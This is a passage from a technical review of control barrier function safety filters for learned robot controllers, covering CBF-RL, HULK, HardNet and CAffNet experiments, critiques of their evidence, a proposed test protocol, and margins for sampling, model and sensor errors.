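- In a disc-shaped arena, the filter initially created two resting points on the border, one of them stable. After training, neither appeared in the simulations.
- With one round obstacle, training replaced a stable resting point with an unstable one.
- With five elliptical obstacles in a box, there were three stable resting points and one unstable one. After training, only unstable ones remained and every sampled trajectory reached the goal.

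With a continuous controller, the best possible result around an obstacle is an unstable resting point. From some starting positions the robot passes the obstacle on one side, and from others it passes on the other side. From the positions that separate these two groups, it passes on neither side. In practice, a small disturbance is enough to free the robot.

Chen and colleagues judged the resting points from simulated trajectories. Their theorem covers the stability of the nominal controller and the convergence of training, but not whether training removes every stable resting point. They also tuned only eight numbers, so the result does not show that the approach works for a neural network with thousands of weights.

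CAffNet's unicycle experiment directly compares joint training with later enforcement. When Zhao and colleagues trained the network without its layer and added the projection afterwards, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. With joint training, it arrived near the goal without a collision. The obstacle rows in that experiment limit only the robot's speed, so a likely explanation is that the network had learned to drive through the obstacle and the projection could only stop it. Joint training would penalize getting stuck, because the cost keeps growing while the robot stands still. The result is qualitative, and Zhao and colleagues give no success rate, cost or number of trials, so how often later enforcement fails is unknown.

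### CBF-RL: filtering only during training

A filter can be hard to run on a humanoid robot, which has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore filter a policy's actions while training it in simulation, then deploy it without the filter. They use a simplified model in which the action v is the rate of change of the position q. The filter then has the usual closed-form solution for a single linear constraint, here ∇h·v ≥ −αh, which runs quickly in thousands of parallel simulations.

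The row is meant for continuous time, but the simulator moves in steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that after k steps

h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(q₀) − μ/(αΔt),

where μ is the largest error from treating h as linear over one step. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. For example, suppose the robot must stay inside a disc of radius 1 m, with h = 1 − |q|² and α = 1 per second. If it moves at no more than 1 m/s in steps of 0.01 s, μ is at most 0.0001 and h cannot fall below −0.01, an overshoot of about 5 mm. The theorem assumes that h is smooth, whereas the navigation test below uses the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has kinks where two are equally near.

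Filtering alone gives the policy no reason to propose safe actions. At (−2, 0), in front of the disc, the proposals (2, 0) and (0.75, 0) both result in a speed of 0.75 m/s and earn the same task reward. This is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of the blocked gradient. Yang and colleagues add a reward that depends on the proposal,

r = min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where v_safe is the filtered velocity and σ sets the scale of the second part. It is zero if the proposal satisfies the row. With σ = 0.5, it is −1.2 for a proposal of (1, 0) and −6.0 for (2, 0). The first part of the formula grows with the violation, while the exponential part levels off at −1. With one row, both depend on the same quantity, because the length of the correction is the violation divided by ‖∇h‖.

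The main ablation used a velocity-controlled robot in a walled arena with randomly placed obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 test environments.

| Used in training | Filter at deployment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | Yes | 99.0% |
| Filter and reward | No | 92.7% |
| Reward only | No | 91.9% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% |
| Neither | No | 51.4% |

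When the filter was removed, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one, which suggests that it had come to depend on the corrections. Most of the success without a run-time filter seems to come from the added reward. Training with both the filter and the reward differed from training with the reward alone by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the sampling error. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's velocity, the difference grew to 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up convergence.

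Removing the filter still raised failures from 1.0% to 7.3% for the policy trained with both parts, so training did not fully replace the filter.

The policy trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward is a weak baseline. Its reward function subtracts 1 for a collision but gives up to 20 for a single step towards the goal, so the main deterrent is the progress it loses if a collision ends the run. The added safety reward has a weight of 100. The ablation also did not test adding a filter to a policy trained without one.

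Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The policies set targets for twelve leg and hip joints 50 times a second. For obstacle avoidance, h was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, both treated as cylinders. A camera located the obstacles, and the robot changed its velocity to avoid them even when the operator's command would have caused a collision.

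For stairs, h was the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, so the row discouraged the robot from hitting the riser with its toe. The robot could not see the stairs and relied on its joint and motion sensors. It climbed wooden steps 14 cm high and concrete steps outdoors. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, where a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. The stair training also included other changes, such as a penalty on the force on the swinging foot, so this comparison may not isolate the barrier's effect. Yang and colleagues describe successful runs but do not report a success rate on hardware.

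### HULK: balance under heavy loads

In October 2026, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, applied CBF-RL to a G1 that carries heavy objects. Their barrier is based on the capture point, the place on the ground where the robot would have to support its weight to come to a stop. In a simple pendulum model it is

ξ = c + (dc/dt)/ω₀, with ω₀ = √(g/z),

where c is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, z is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With z = 0.7 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the capture point is about 13 cm ahead of the centre of mass. The barrier is

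h = 1 − d/d_max,

where d is the distance from the capture point, adjusted for the load, to the area under the feet or the next footstep. The designer chooses the largest acceptable distance, d_max.

Even during training, the filter does not strictly enforce the constraint, because it uses an approximate gradient and limits the correction to 30% of the joint movement the policy requests. With the same cap in the disc example, a command of 2 m/s would fall only to 1.4 m/s, although the constraint allows at most 0.75 m/s. Dang and colleagues state that this filter and the unfiltered deployed policy "do not inherit the ideal invariance guarantee".

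The barrier still improved balance in several simulated tests. With a 10 kg load on each forearm, it reduced the error in sideways velocity from 0.257 to 0.142 m/s and the error in forward velocity from 0.242 to 0.210 m/s. In separate push tests, the farthest the capture point moved beyond the feet averaged 0.16 m, compared with 0.25 m without the barrier, and the largest push the robot survived in every direction rose from 110 to 130 N. But when a 40 N force pulled on each wrist during walking, the version with the barrier followed velocity commands less accurately. Each version was a single trained policy, so some of these differences may come from chance variation in training.

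The hardware tests used another policy, which learned to imitate both the barrier-trained policy and one trained to hold objects against the torso. It completed 17 of 18 trials of pushing or pulling a cart and carrying various loads, more than any of the three controllers it was compared with. The tests did not include a version trained without the barrier, so they do not show how much the barrier contributed.

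### Keeping the filter but needing it less

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use a similar penalty in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* but keep the filter at deployment. Their test case is a four-legged robot, which may stumble for several steps before it falls, so a constraint on the next instant can act too late. They train a group of networks on simulated runs to predict whether the robot will avoid failure over a fixed number of future steps, and use a pessimistic average of the predictions in place of a designed barrier function h.

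The filter requires that an action does not lower this predicted safety too quickly. Approximating the prediction as linear near the proposed action u₀ gives one row, a·u ≥ c, and the filtered action is

u = u₀ + a max(0, c − a·u₀)/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ).

Here σ measures how much the networks disagree, and λ is the penalty weight on a slack variable. If σ²/λ equals ‖a‖², the filter makes only half the correction the constraint requires. It therefore corrects less in unfamiliar states, where the networks tend to disagree. The pessimistic average partly offsets this by lowering the predicted safety there.

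The filter is differentiable, so Ju and colleagues can train through it. They add an anticipation loss to the objective of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This loss is the squared distance between the policy's average action and the filtered one, so minimizing it teaches the policy to propose actions that need less correction. Smaller corrections also keep the linear approximation more accurate.

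In simulation on a model of the Unitree Go2, the method had higher success rates than PPO alone and PPO with a different learned barrier. The tests covered flat and uneven ground, with either random errors in the actions or sudden pushes. The advantage over PPO alone was greatest when disturbances were frequent. Predicting 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. Predictions 50 steps ahead were harder to learn and often made the filter too restrictive, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate.

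Keeping this filter does not guarantee safety, because its constraint comes from a learned prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the filter can allow an action that leads to a fall. The learned backup policies of Yun, Li and Azizan avoid this problem, because the computer simulates each backup manoeuvre before relying on it. But the simulation requires an accurate model of the dynamics, whereas the main version of Ju and colleagues' filter needs no model at deployment.

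## Testing constraint satisfaction in closed-loop simulation

Researchers mostly compare these controllers in simulation. They draw starting states from some region, run each trained policy from each one, and compute the violation max(0, A(x)u − b(x)) of each constraint row at every time step. They usually report the largest and mean violations and the share of constraints violated, along with the trajectories' objective values and the computing time.

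Theorems guarantee that HardNet and CAffNet satisfy their constraints under certain assumptions. Simulation adds little to these proofs, but it can reveal a bug in the code or a state where an assumption fails. It also measures the control cost, which the theorems do not cover.

### Broken rows and collisions

A controller can violate a CBF condition without the robot hitting anything. Suppose the acceleration-controlled robot is at (−2, 0), moving towards the unit disc at 0.5 m/s. Its row is 4u₁ ≤ −0.5, which requires it to brake. If it coasts for half a second instead, it violates the row the whole time, and the violation grows from 0.5 to 0.94. The robot is still 0.75 m from the disc, and it is still in the safe set because ψ₁, which the row is meant to keep non-negative, has only fallen from 1 to 0.31. Braking at 0.27 m/s² at that point would satisfy the row again.

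A thorough test therefore records row violations, the smallest value of each barrier and the smallest distance to an obstacle. Dividing a row's violation by the row's length, ‖a‖, gives the distance from the command to the nearest one that satisfies the row, regardless of how the row is scaled. For the coasting robot, the initial violation of 0.5 becomes 0.125 m/s², the braking the robot needed to satisfy the row.

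### HardNet's unicycle test

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on the acceleration-controlled unicycle with two elliptical obstacles. The robot starts at rest with x_p between −4 and −3.5 m, y_p between 0 and 0.5 m, and a heading between 22.5° and 45° clockwise from the x-axis. Its goal is the origin. Each simulation lasts one second, in 50 steps of 0.02 s. The table gives averages over five runs of the experiment, with standard deviations of the cost in brackets.

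| Controller | Cost | Maximum violation | Mean violation | Test time (ms) | Training time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-QP | 948 (0) | 0 | 0 | 579 | none |
| Plain network | 422 (0.2) | 158 | 119 | 0.23 | 256 |
| Network with penalty | 480 (0.5) | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.22 | 255 |
| DC3 | 480 (0.7) | 6.9 | 3.9 | 15.7 | 638 |
| HardNet | 519 (8.7) | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 370 |

Only the CBF-QP and HardNet had no violations, and HardNet's cost was 45% lower than the CBF-QP's. The plain network had the lowest cost because nothing in its training discouraged it from driving through the obstacles. DC3's correction steps seem to have had almost no effect here. DC3 matched the cost and violations of the network with a penalty but took about 70 times as long to run.

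Min and Azizan sum the violations in this table along each trajectory. In their general definition, the maximum is the larger of the two rows' totals, the mean is the average of the two totals, and both are averaged over the test starts. If that definition applies here, the network with a penalty violated one row by a total of 6.9 and the other by about 1.0, which over 50 steps is 0.14 and 0.02 per step. Totals are hard to compare between experiments because halving the time step roughly doubles them. Averaging over starts can also hide a few very bad runs.

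In the trajectories that Min and Azizan plot, the penalised network and DC3 appear to avoid both obstacles. They note that these controllers still violate the safety constraints, which are stricter than avoiding a collision, but they do not report collision rates or distances to the obstacles. HardNet's cost was 8% higher than the penalised network's. It offers a guarantee that the penalised network lacks, but it is unclear whether this prevented any collisions in the test.

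The costs also imply very hard acceleration. A robot that stood still for the whole second would have an average cost of about 1,420, nearly all of it from its distance to the origin. To get the average down to 519 from a standing start about 3.75 m away, the robot has to accelerate at more than 15 m/s² at some point, about one and a half times the acceleration of free fall. Few wheeled robots could do this, but the experiment has no acceleration limits.

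HardNet's test time was about 200 times shorter than the CBF-QP's. Part of this gap may come from the solver software. Min and Azizan do not name the solver or say whether it solved problems in batches. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2026) describes Πnet, a splitting-based layer that solves a batch of constrained problems significantly faster than traditional solvers. A CBF-QP solved this way would be a stronger baseline for speed.

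### CAffNet's unicycle test

Zhao and colleagues used the speed-controlled unicycle with three polygonal obstacles and thirteen rows. They trained each network on 15 s simulations, in steps of 0.1 s, from 300 random starts with the robot facing the origin. They give one test start, at (−4.5, 0) with a heading of 0.5 rad. According to their published coordinates, two of the three obstacles lie across the straight line from there to the goal.

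The training loss penalized constraint violations for both the plain network and HardNet. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations of the cost in brackets.

| | Plain network | HardNet | CAffNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (× 10⁵) | 4.4 (0.5) | 4.5 (0.4) | 8.6 (2.3) |
| Maximum violation | 0.1295 | 0.1305 | 0 |
| Mean violation | 0.0102 | 0.0103 | 0 |
| Constraints violated | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
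| Training time per epoch (s) | 2.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| Test time (s) | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.56 |

Zhao and colleagues call the system a single integrator in the original table's caption, but this is probably a mistake, because their text describes a unicycle and discusses these figures as the unicycle's results. Their single-integrator experiment, which tested the learned gain, appears in a different paper and has very different costs.

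In the test run that Zhao and colleagues plot, CAffNet brought the robot close to the goal without a collision. HardNet also got close but hit an obstacle. The plain network hit an obstacle too and ended up far from the goal, even though it has the lowest cost in the table. This is because the researchers average the cost over the training starts but measure violations on the test samples, so the two sets of figures describe different trajectories.

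CAffNet's average cost is nearly double the others'. Some increase is natural, because driving around an obstacle takes longer than driving through it. But the cost also includes a final term of 10⁶ times the squared distance from the goal, so a robot stuck 2 m away adds at least 4 million. If about one start in eleven ended that way, those failures would account for the whole difference from HardNet. Zhao and colleagues do not report a success rate, which would help show whether the increase comes from slightly longer routes everywhere or from a few complete failures.

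The violation figures make sense if the reported "maximum" of 0.13 is the largest violation at each time step, averaged over all steps. If only one of the thirteen constraint rows is violated at a time, the mean should be about a thirteenth of that maximum, and 0.1295/13 = 0.0100 matches the reported mean. If 0.13 were instead the largest violation in the whole test, with only 2.6% of the constraints violated, the mean over all constraints could not exceed 0.026 × 0.13 = 0.0034, about a third of the reported value.

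On this reading, the violated constraint rows exceeded their limits by 0.0102/0.026 ≈ 0.39 on average, so the worst violation was at least three times the reported maximum. The maxima of 1.13 and 5.59 in the single-integrator experiment follow the same pattern and probably also understate the worst case. The 2.6% share looks small because most of the thirteen rows don't involve the nearest obstacle. If only one row was violated at a time, the robot violated a constraint in about a third of all time steps.

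### Why HardNet succeeds in one test and fails in the other

HardNet's theorem allows at most one constraint row per control input. Min and Azizan's test meets this limit, with two rows for two inputs, but the test by Zhao and colleagues has thirteen rows. They chose more constraints than network outputs to demonstrate CAffNet's advantage.

The formula for the pseudoinverse shows how little of a violation HardNet can remove in this case. Nine of the thirteen rows involve the speed v: three for the obstacles, four for the position bounds and two for the speed limits. If the proposal breaks only one obstacle row, in which v has the coefficient c, the correction removes a fraction c²/S of the violation, where S is the sum of the squared coefficients of v in all nine rows. The four position bounds together contribute 2 to S at every heading, and the two speed limits contribute another 2. For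 a correctly scaled barrier, c is at most 1, so HardNet removes at most a fifth of the violation.

For example, if an obstacle's row allows the robot 0.1 m/s and the network proposes 0.6 m/s, HardNet outputs at least 0.5 m/s. HardNet also accepts two-sided rows, but combining opposite limits this way raises the fraction to at most a third. This may be why HardNet's violations are almost identical to the plain network's in the table.

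Merging the rows into two intervals first would restore HardNet's guarantee. The test is therefore evidence only that CAffNet works with redundant rows as given, while an engineer must simplify them before using HardNet, which is not always possible.

### The fixed-wing aircraft

CAffNet and CAffNet-Lite differ only when a system has three or more inputs. To compare them, Zhao and colleagues simulated a fixed-wing aircraft with three inputs: acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate. The state has three variables for position, three for orientation and one for speed. The model and the nominal controller come from *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024).

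The aircraft has to stay on the permitted side of geofences, which are flat boundaries in space. For each geofence, the starting function is

h = n·(r − r₀) − ρ,

where r is the aircraft's position, r₀ is a point on the boundary, n is a unit vector pointing to the permitted side and ρ is a margin. As with the acceleration-controlled robot, the rate of change of h contains none of the inputs, so the rows need a more elaborate barrier.

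Zhao and colleagues generated training data by flying the nominal controller for 300 s from each of ten random safe states. They then trained CAffNet and CAffNet-Lite, each with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the nominal commands for 1,000 epochs. Both networks satisfied every constraint and steered the aircraft away from the geofences. CAffNet-Lite took less time to train and test, while CAffNet reached a lower mean cost. They explain that CAffNet converges in fewer epochs because it has more candidate projections. Since each epoch takes longer for CAffNet, comparing the two after equal training time would show more clearly which is preferable.

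This test is weak evidence that the enforcement layer is needed. The nominal controller that the networks imitate already uses a smoothed version of the geofence conditions, so even a network without the layer might have stayed clear of the boundaries. Zhao and colleagues did not include such a network in the comparison or report how often the layer changed a command.

### Gaps in the evidence

Five random seeds are enough to detect large differences but not to measure them precisely. For the unicycle, a standard 95% confidence interval for how much CAffNet's cost exceeds HardNet's runs from roughly 1.3 × 10⁵ to 6.9 × 10⁵. CAffNet's cost is therefore probably higher, but it could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.5 times HardNet's.

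The number of starting states matters too. If a controller has no violations in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n once n is large. Time steps within a run do not count toward n, because each state depends on the one before. A thousand starts without a violation would bring the limit down to 0.3%. Five networks tested from one start each give a limit of 45%. For CAffNet, the theorem is a much better reason for confidence than the test, but no theorem covers how often the robot reaches its goal.

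All of these experiments involve a single vehicle avoiding fixed obstacles or boundaries. The unicycle tests could not reveal conflicting constraints. In CAffNet's test, standing still satisfies every row at every safe state. In HardNet's test, the inputs are unlimited, so an acceptable input exists wherever the two rows are independent. Neither test includes the hardest problem for barrier methods, a machine that cannot brake or turn hard enough. The aircraft cannot stop, but its networks learned from a controller that could already avoid the geofences.

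The simulators use the same equations of motion as the constraint rows, so the tests do not measure sensitivity to model error. The 2024 aircraft paper tested its controllers on a high-fidelity dynamical model as well as the simple one.

Reported violations are also rounded, so an entry of 0.00 could be a violation of up to 0.005. HardNet and CAffNet often place the command exactly on the limit of a row, where arithmetic rounding errors can push it slightly over. In single precision, numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart, so errors of that size are normal and usually harmless. They matter more for CAffNet's code, which discards any candidate that violates a row and, without a small tolerance, could discard the correct one. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, study the broader problem of guaranteeing that a neural network controller is safe when its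 arithmetic has finite precision.

The most important missing comparison is with the same trained network filtered afterwards by a CBF-QP. In Min and Azizan's test, the CBF-QP filters only the nominal controller, so the comparison changes both whether there is a learned correction and how the constraints are enforced. The penalised network had a cost of 480 and violated its constraints only slightly. With a CBF-QP added, its cost might have stayed below HardNet's 519, and training with HardNet's layer would then have brought no benefit in this task. The filtered network might also have got stuck, which Zhao and colleagues say happens more often with a later filter than with CAffNet, though they give no rates.

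### A test protocol

The following protocol would fill most of these gaps without any new hardware.

1. **Policies.** Train a plain network, a penalised network and a network with the enforcement layer, all with the same size and training time. Test the plain and penalised networks both with and without a CBF-QP, and include the nominal controller with a CBF-QP. For CAffNet, add a version with the null-space term w fixed at zero. For HardNet, merge redundant rows first.
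2. **Seeds and starts.** Train at least 20 networks per method, which halves the standard error compared with five. Run each from the same 1,000 safe starts, none of them used in training, and include many close to obstacles or directly behind them. Using identical starts makes small differences easier to detect.
3. **Tasks.** Vary the obstacle layout between training and testing. Include moving obstacles and at least one system that cannot stop quickly, such as the car with weak brakes. Count the states where no input satisfies the rows separately from those where the controller breaks rows that it could have satisfied.
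4. **Safety measures.** Report the single worst violation, divided by the length of its row, and the share of runs with any violation. Add the smallest barrier value and the smallest true distance to an obstacle. State the numerical tolerance and do not round anything larger to zero.
5. **Performance measures.** Give the share of runs that reach the goal, collide, get stuck or run out of time. Compare costs on the test starts, both over all runs and over those where every method reaches the goal, so that a few stuck robots do not dominate the average.
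6. **Computing time.** Measure the median and the slowest time for one command on the kind of processor the robot would carry. A time for a whole batch on a graphics card is useful for planning the training but does not show whether the controller can meet its deadline.
7. **Model error.** Repeat the runs with a heavier vehicle, delayed inputs and a simulator that takes much shorter time steps than the controller.

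With 20 networks and 1,000 starts, the protocol needs 20,000 runs per method and task. This is practical at the speeds reported for the unicycle. If CAffNet's 1.56 s is the time for a single 15 s run, 20,000 runs would take under nine hours on one graphics card, and less in batches. Training would take longer. The comparison between the jointly trained network and the penalised network with a CBF-QP should come first, because it could use the existing HardNet experiment and would show whether training through the layer is worth the extra time.

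## When a satisfied constraint still lets the system leave the safe set

A system can leave the safe set even when the computed constraint violation stays at zero, because real controllers update their commands at intervals, rely on approximate models, and estimate the state from noisy sensors.

### Holding the input between updates

Suppose a velocity-controlled robot must stay inside the unit disc, so h(x) = 1 − |x|² and the CBF condition is −2x·u ≥ −α(h). The robot is on the edge at (1, 0) and moves along it with u = (0, 1). Both sides of the condition are zero, so the command satisfies it exactly. If the computer holds that command for 0.1 s, the robot travels in a straight line to (1, 0.1). There h = −0.01, and the robot is 5 mm outside the disc.

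Later updates make this worse. With α(h) = h, the condition at the new position requires h to rise at only 0.01 per second, while each straight step lowers h by another 0.01. If the nominal controller keeps requesting 1 m/s along the edge, h settles near −0.1, which puts the system about 5 cm outside the safe set even though every command satisfies its constraint.

To find a margin that prevents this, let T be the time between updates and let η bound how fast the rate of change of h can fall while the input is constant. A time τ after an update,

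h(τ) ≥ h(0) + τ dh/dt − ½τ²η,

where dh/dt is the rate at the update. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, therefore require

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −(γ/T)h(x) + ½Tη, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

(They define the safe set as h ≤ 0, so the signs here are reversed.) Substituting this into the first inequality gives

h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h(0) + ½ητ(T − τ).

Neither term can be negative between τ = 0 and τ = T, so the system stays in the safe set both at and between updates. The condition is still linear in u, so a CBF-QP, HardNet or CAffNet can enforce it as an ordinary constraint row.

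In the disc, the second derivative of h under a constant input is −2|u|². With a speed limit of 1 m/s, η = 2 and the margin ½Tη is 0.1. At (1, 0) the row becomes 2u₁ ≤ −0.1, so the robot must move inwards at 0.05 m/s or faster. If it moves inwards at 0.05 m/s and uses the rest of its speed to move along the edge, it is back on the circle after 0.1 s, so a smaller margin would let it leave the disc.

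Earlier methods kept the original CBF condition true throughout the interval by bounding how far each of its terms could drift, which is safe but much more cautious. For the disc with α(h) = h, the oldest margin that Breeden and colleagues examine is 0.44, which stops outward motion 25 cm from the edge. Their own condition, with γ = 1, stops it 5 mm from the edge. This distance shrinks with the square of T, while the distances under the earlier methods shrink roughly in proportion to T once T is small.

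Breeden and colleagues simulated a unicycle passing a round obstacle, with updates every 0.1 s and speeds of up to 5 units per second. Under their condition, the strip of safe states that the unicycle may be unable to enter was 0.013 wide, measured in units of h, compared with at least 0.53 under the alternatives. The oldest margin contains an exponential of the system's Lipschitz constants, which made its strip about 10⁴² wide. In a second test, the unicycle got through a corridor 0.3 units wide under the new condition but stopped under all the other conditions.

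The margin uses some of the actuators' authority, so the constraint can become infeasible. Breeden and colleagues prove that it stays feasible if some allowed input always satisfies the original condition with slack and the update interval T is short enough. Their formula allows updates up to one second apart in the disc.

### Predicting the next state

Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions via Approximate Discrete Time Models*, replace the derivative of h with a prediction. If F(x, u) is the predicted state one period later, the input must satisfy

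h(F(x, u)) − h(x) ≥ −Tα(h(x)).

The prediction comes from a Runge–Kutta formula, a standard way to approximate the solution of a differential equation. For the velocity-controlled robot, the simplest formula, x + Tu, is exact. At the disc's edge, the acceptable command nearest to (0, 1) is then (−0.05, 0.995), which takes the robot to another point on the circle.

For other systems, the prediction has some error. Taylor and colleagues assume one-step consistency, which means the error in a single step shrinks faster than T. They then prove practical safety, which means that for any tolerance R, sufficiently frequent updates keep the state within R of the safe set at the update times. The guarantee does not cover the time between updates. For example, a robot that moves 0.1 m in a straight line between two points on the edge of a round obstacle of radius 1 m cuts 1.25 mm into it. Taylor and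 colleagues argue that such violations may be too small to matter at high update rates, and that margins covering them depend on quantities that are hard to estimate.

With a suitable prediction formula, the method also avoids the chain of functions that higher-order barriers need. If the input is an acceleration u, the midpoint rule predicts the position p + Tv + ½T²u, which depends directly on u. But the coefficient ½T² is small, so the required inputs can be large. In one of Taylor and colleagues' tests, a pendulum must stay above an angle of −0.1 rad. If it reaches that angle moving outwards at 5 rad/s and T = 0.05 s, the condition requires an acceleration of 200 rad/s², and halving T doubles this. Their controller has no torque limits. The constraint is also not always linear in u, and HardNet's and CAffNet's formulas cannot handle it when it is nonlinear. A convex solver can handle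 it under the conditions they give for the constraint to be convex.

In simulations of single and double pendulums, the largest distance from the safe set decreased once updates were frequent enough. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) extends a second-order expansion like Breeden and colleagues' to barriers of higher relative degree. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) covers the time between updates while allowing for moving obstacles and an uncertain model. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) addresses groups of robots, some of which may be hostile.

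### Controllers whose output jumps

CAffNet's null-space term can make its output jump as the state changes, and a differential equation with a jump may have no solution in the ordinary sense. Suppose dx/dt = −1 for x > 0 and dx/dt = 1 for x ≤ 0. The state moves to zero from either side and has to stay there, which requires a velocity of 0, but the equation sets the velocity at zero to 1.

Aleksei Filippov's definition of a solution resolves this. At each state, it takes the velocities at nearby states, ignoring sets of zero volume, and allows any weighted average of them. A Filippov solution is a continuous path whose velocity is in this allowed set at almost every time. It approximates the system's motion under a real controller that switches rapidly back and forth. In the example, the allowed velocities at zero range from −1 to 1, so the state can rest there.

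The proof by Zhao and colleagues has three steps. Each of CAffNet's candidate outputs varies continuously with the state, as do A(x) and b(x), so the limits of the output on both sides of a jump satisfy the rows at the jump. The acceptable inputs form a convex set, so any weighted average of those limits also satisfies the rows. Every Filippov solution therefore satisfies the CBF inequality at almost every time, and h stays non-negative by the usual comparison argument. The averaging step would fail if the set were not convex. For example, a rule that a robot must pass an obstacle at 1 m/s or more, on either side, allows velocities of 1 and −1 m/s but not their average, 0.

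Filippov solutions need not be unique, so Zhao and colleagues prove that every solution stays in the safe set, a property called strong invariance. *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Garg and Panagou, 2020) had already shown that discontinuous inputs can keep several safe sets invariant at once. *Control Barrier Functions for Collision Avoidance Between Strongly Convex Regions* (2023) gives a similar result for any measurable controller that satisfies the CBF-QP's constraints at every state.

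The controller also has to satisfy the constraints just outside the safe set. Suppose ẋ = u, the safe states are x ≥ 0, and a controller outputs 0 when x ≥ 0 and −1 when x < 0. It satisfies the CBF condition at every safe state. But because the controller is discontinuous at zero, Filippov solutions can have any velocity from −1 to 0 there, and one of them starts at zero and leaves the safe set. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the constraint rows are feasible at every state. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that its quadratic program is feasible in a neighbourhood of the safe set.

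The theorem by Zhao and colleagues also assumes a continuously differentiable h, a gain term that is locally Lipschitz in h and zero at h = 0, an exact model and state, and enforcement in continuous time. Their simulations used steps of 0.01 s, which matters because of the learned gain a(x). In their arena, the row for the wall at p_x = 1 is u₁ ≤ a(1 − p_x). Suppose a = 200 per second and the robot is 4 mm from the wall. The row allows a speed of 0.8 m/s, which moves the robot 8 mm in one step and leaves it 4 mm past the wall. The row then requires it to retreat at 0.8 m/s or more. If the robot always moves at the limit, it crosses the wall during every step, even though it satisfies the row at every update.

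The system cannot leave the safe set in this way if aT ≤ 1, which limits the gain to 100 per second here. Breeden and colleagues include the same limit in their condition by requiring γ ≤ 1. Zhao and colleagues set no upper limit on the learned gain and measure violations from the rows, so their finding of zero violations does not rule out small crossings of this kind. The speed limit keeps each crossing below 1 cm.

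### Errors in the model

Suppose the true system is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + e, where e collects the errors in f and g. The true rate of change of h then differs from the computed one by ∇h·e. If the error in f is at most ε_f, the error in g is at most ε_g and the input never exceeds u_max, the row

−L_g h(x)u ≤ L_f h(x) + α(h(x)) − ‖∇h(x)‖(ε_f + ε_g u_max)

guarantees the original CBF condition for the true system. An error in f shifts the boundary of the half-space of acceptable inputs. An error in g also tilts it, so its effect grows with the input.

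In the motorway example, a car doing 25 m/s is 45 m behind one doing 20 m/s and has to brake at 2.8 m/s². If the car is 20% heavier than the controller assumes, the same force slows it at 2.3 m/s², and h falls at 0.8 m/s although the boundary condition does not allow it to fall. Computing the constraint for the heaviest possible load prevents this, but an unladen car then brakes harder than it needs to.

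Even without a margin, the system can stay close to the safe set. If ‖∇h‖‖e‖ never exceeds D and α(h) = ch, the error has the same effect as a slack variable of at most D, so h never falls below −D/c if the system starts in the safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) established the general result that a slightly larger set remains invariant under disturbances.

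Suppose a wind blows the robot towards the disc's edge at 0.1 m/s while the nominal controller also pushes it outwards. With α(h) = h, the robot settles about 10 cm outside the disc, and with α(h) = 10h, about 1 cm outside. A larger gain therefore helps against disturbances, although sampling limits how large it can be. With α(h) = h, adding a margin for the wind to the constraint keeps the robot inside, but without wind the robot then stops nearly 10 cm short of the edge.

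An estimate of the disturbance can reduce the margin needed in the control barrier function constraint. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) includes the estimate in the constraint and adds a margin only for the remaining estimation error.

### Errors in the measured state

A controller that receives an estimate x̂ of the true state x evaluates every coefficient of the row in the wrong place. Let l_f, l_g and l_α be the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and α(h(x)). If the estimate is off by at most ε, a margin of

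(l_f + l_g u_max + l_α)ε

is enough. The older sampled-data margins have the same form, since a controller that holds its input is acting on a measurement up to T seconds old.

For the disc with α(h) = h, a speed limit of 1 m/s and an error of up to 5 cm, the margin is about 0.2. Suppose the robot is on the edge at (1, 0), but its sensors place it at (0.95, 0). Without the margin, the constraint allows it to move outwards at up to 0.05 m/s. With the margin, it has to move inwards at at least 0.05 m/s. The drawback is that the robot can't move outwards once its estimated position is within about 11 cm of the edge.

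In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined margins for state error with backup manoeuvres and tested the method on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) also assumes a known bound on the error and considers every state within that distance of the estimate.

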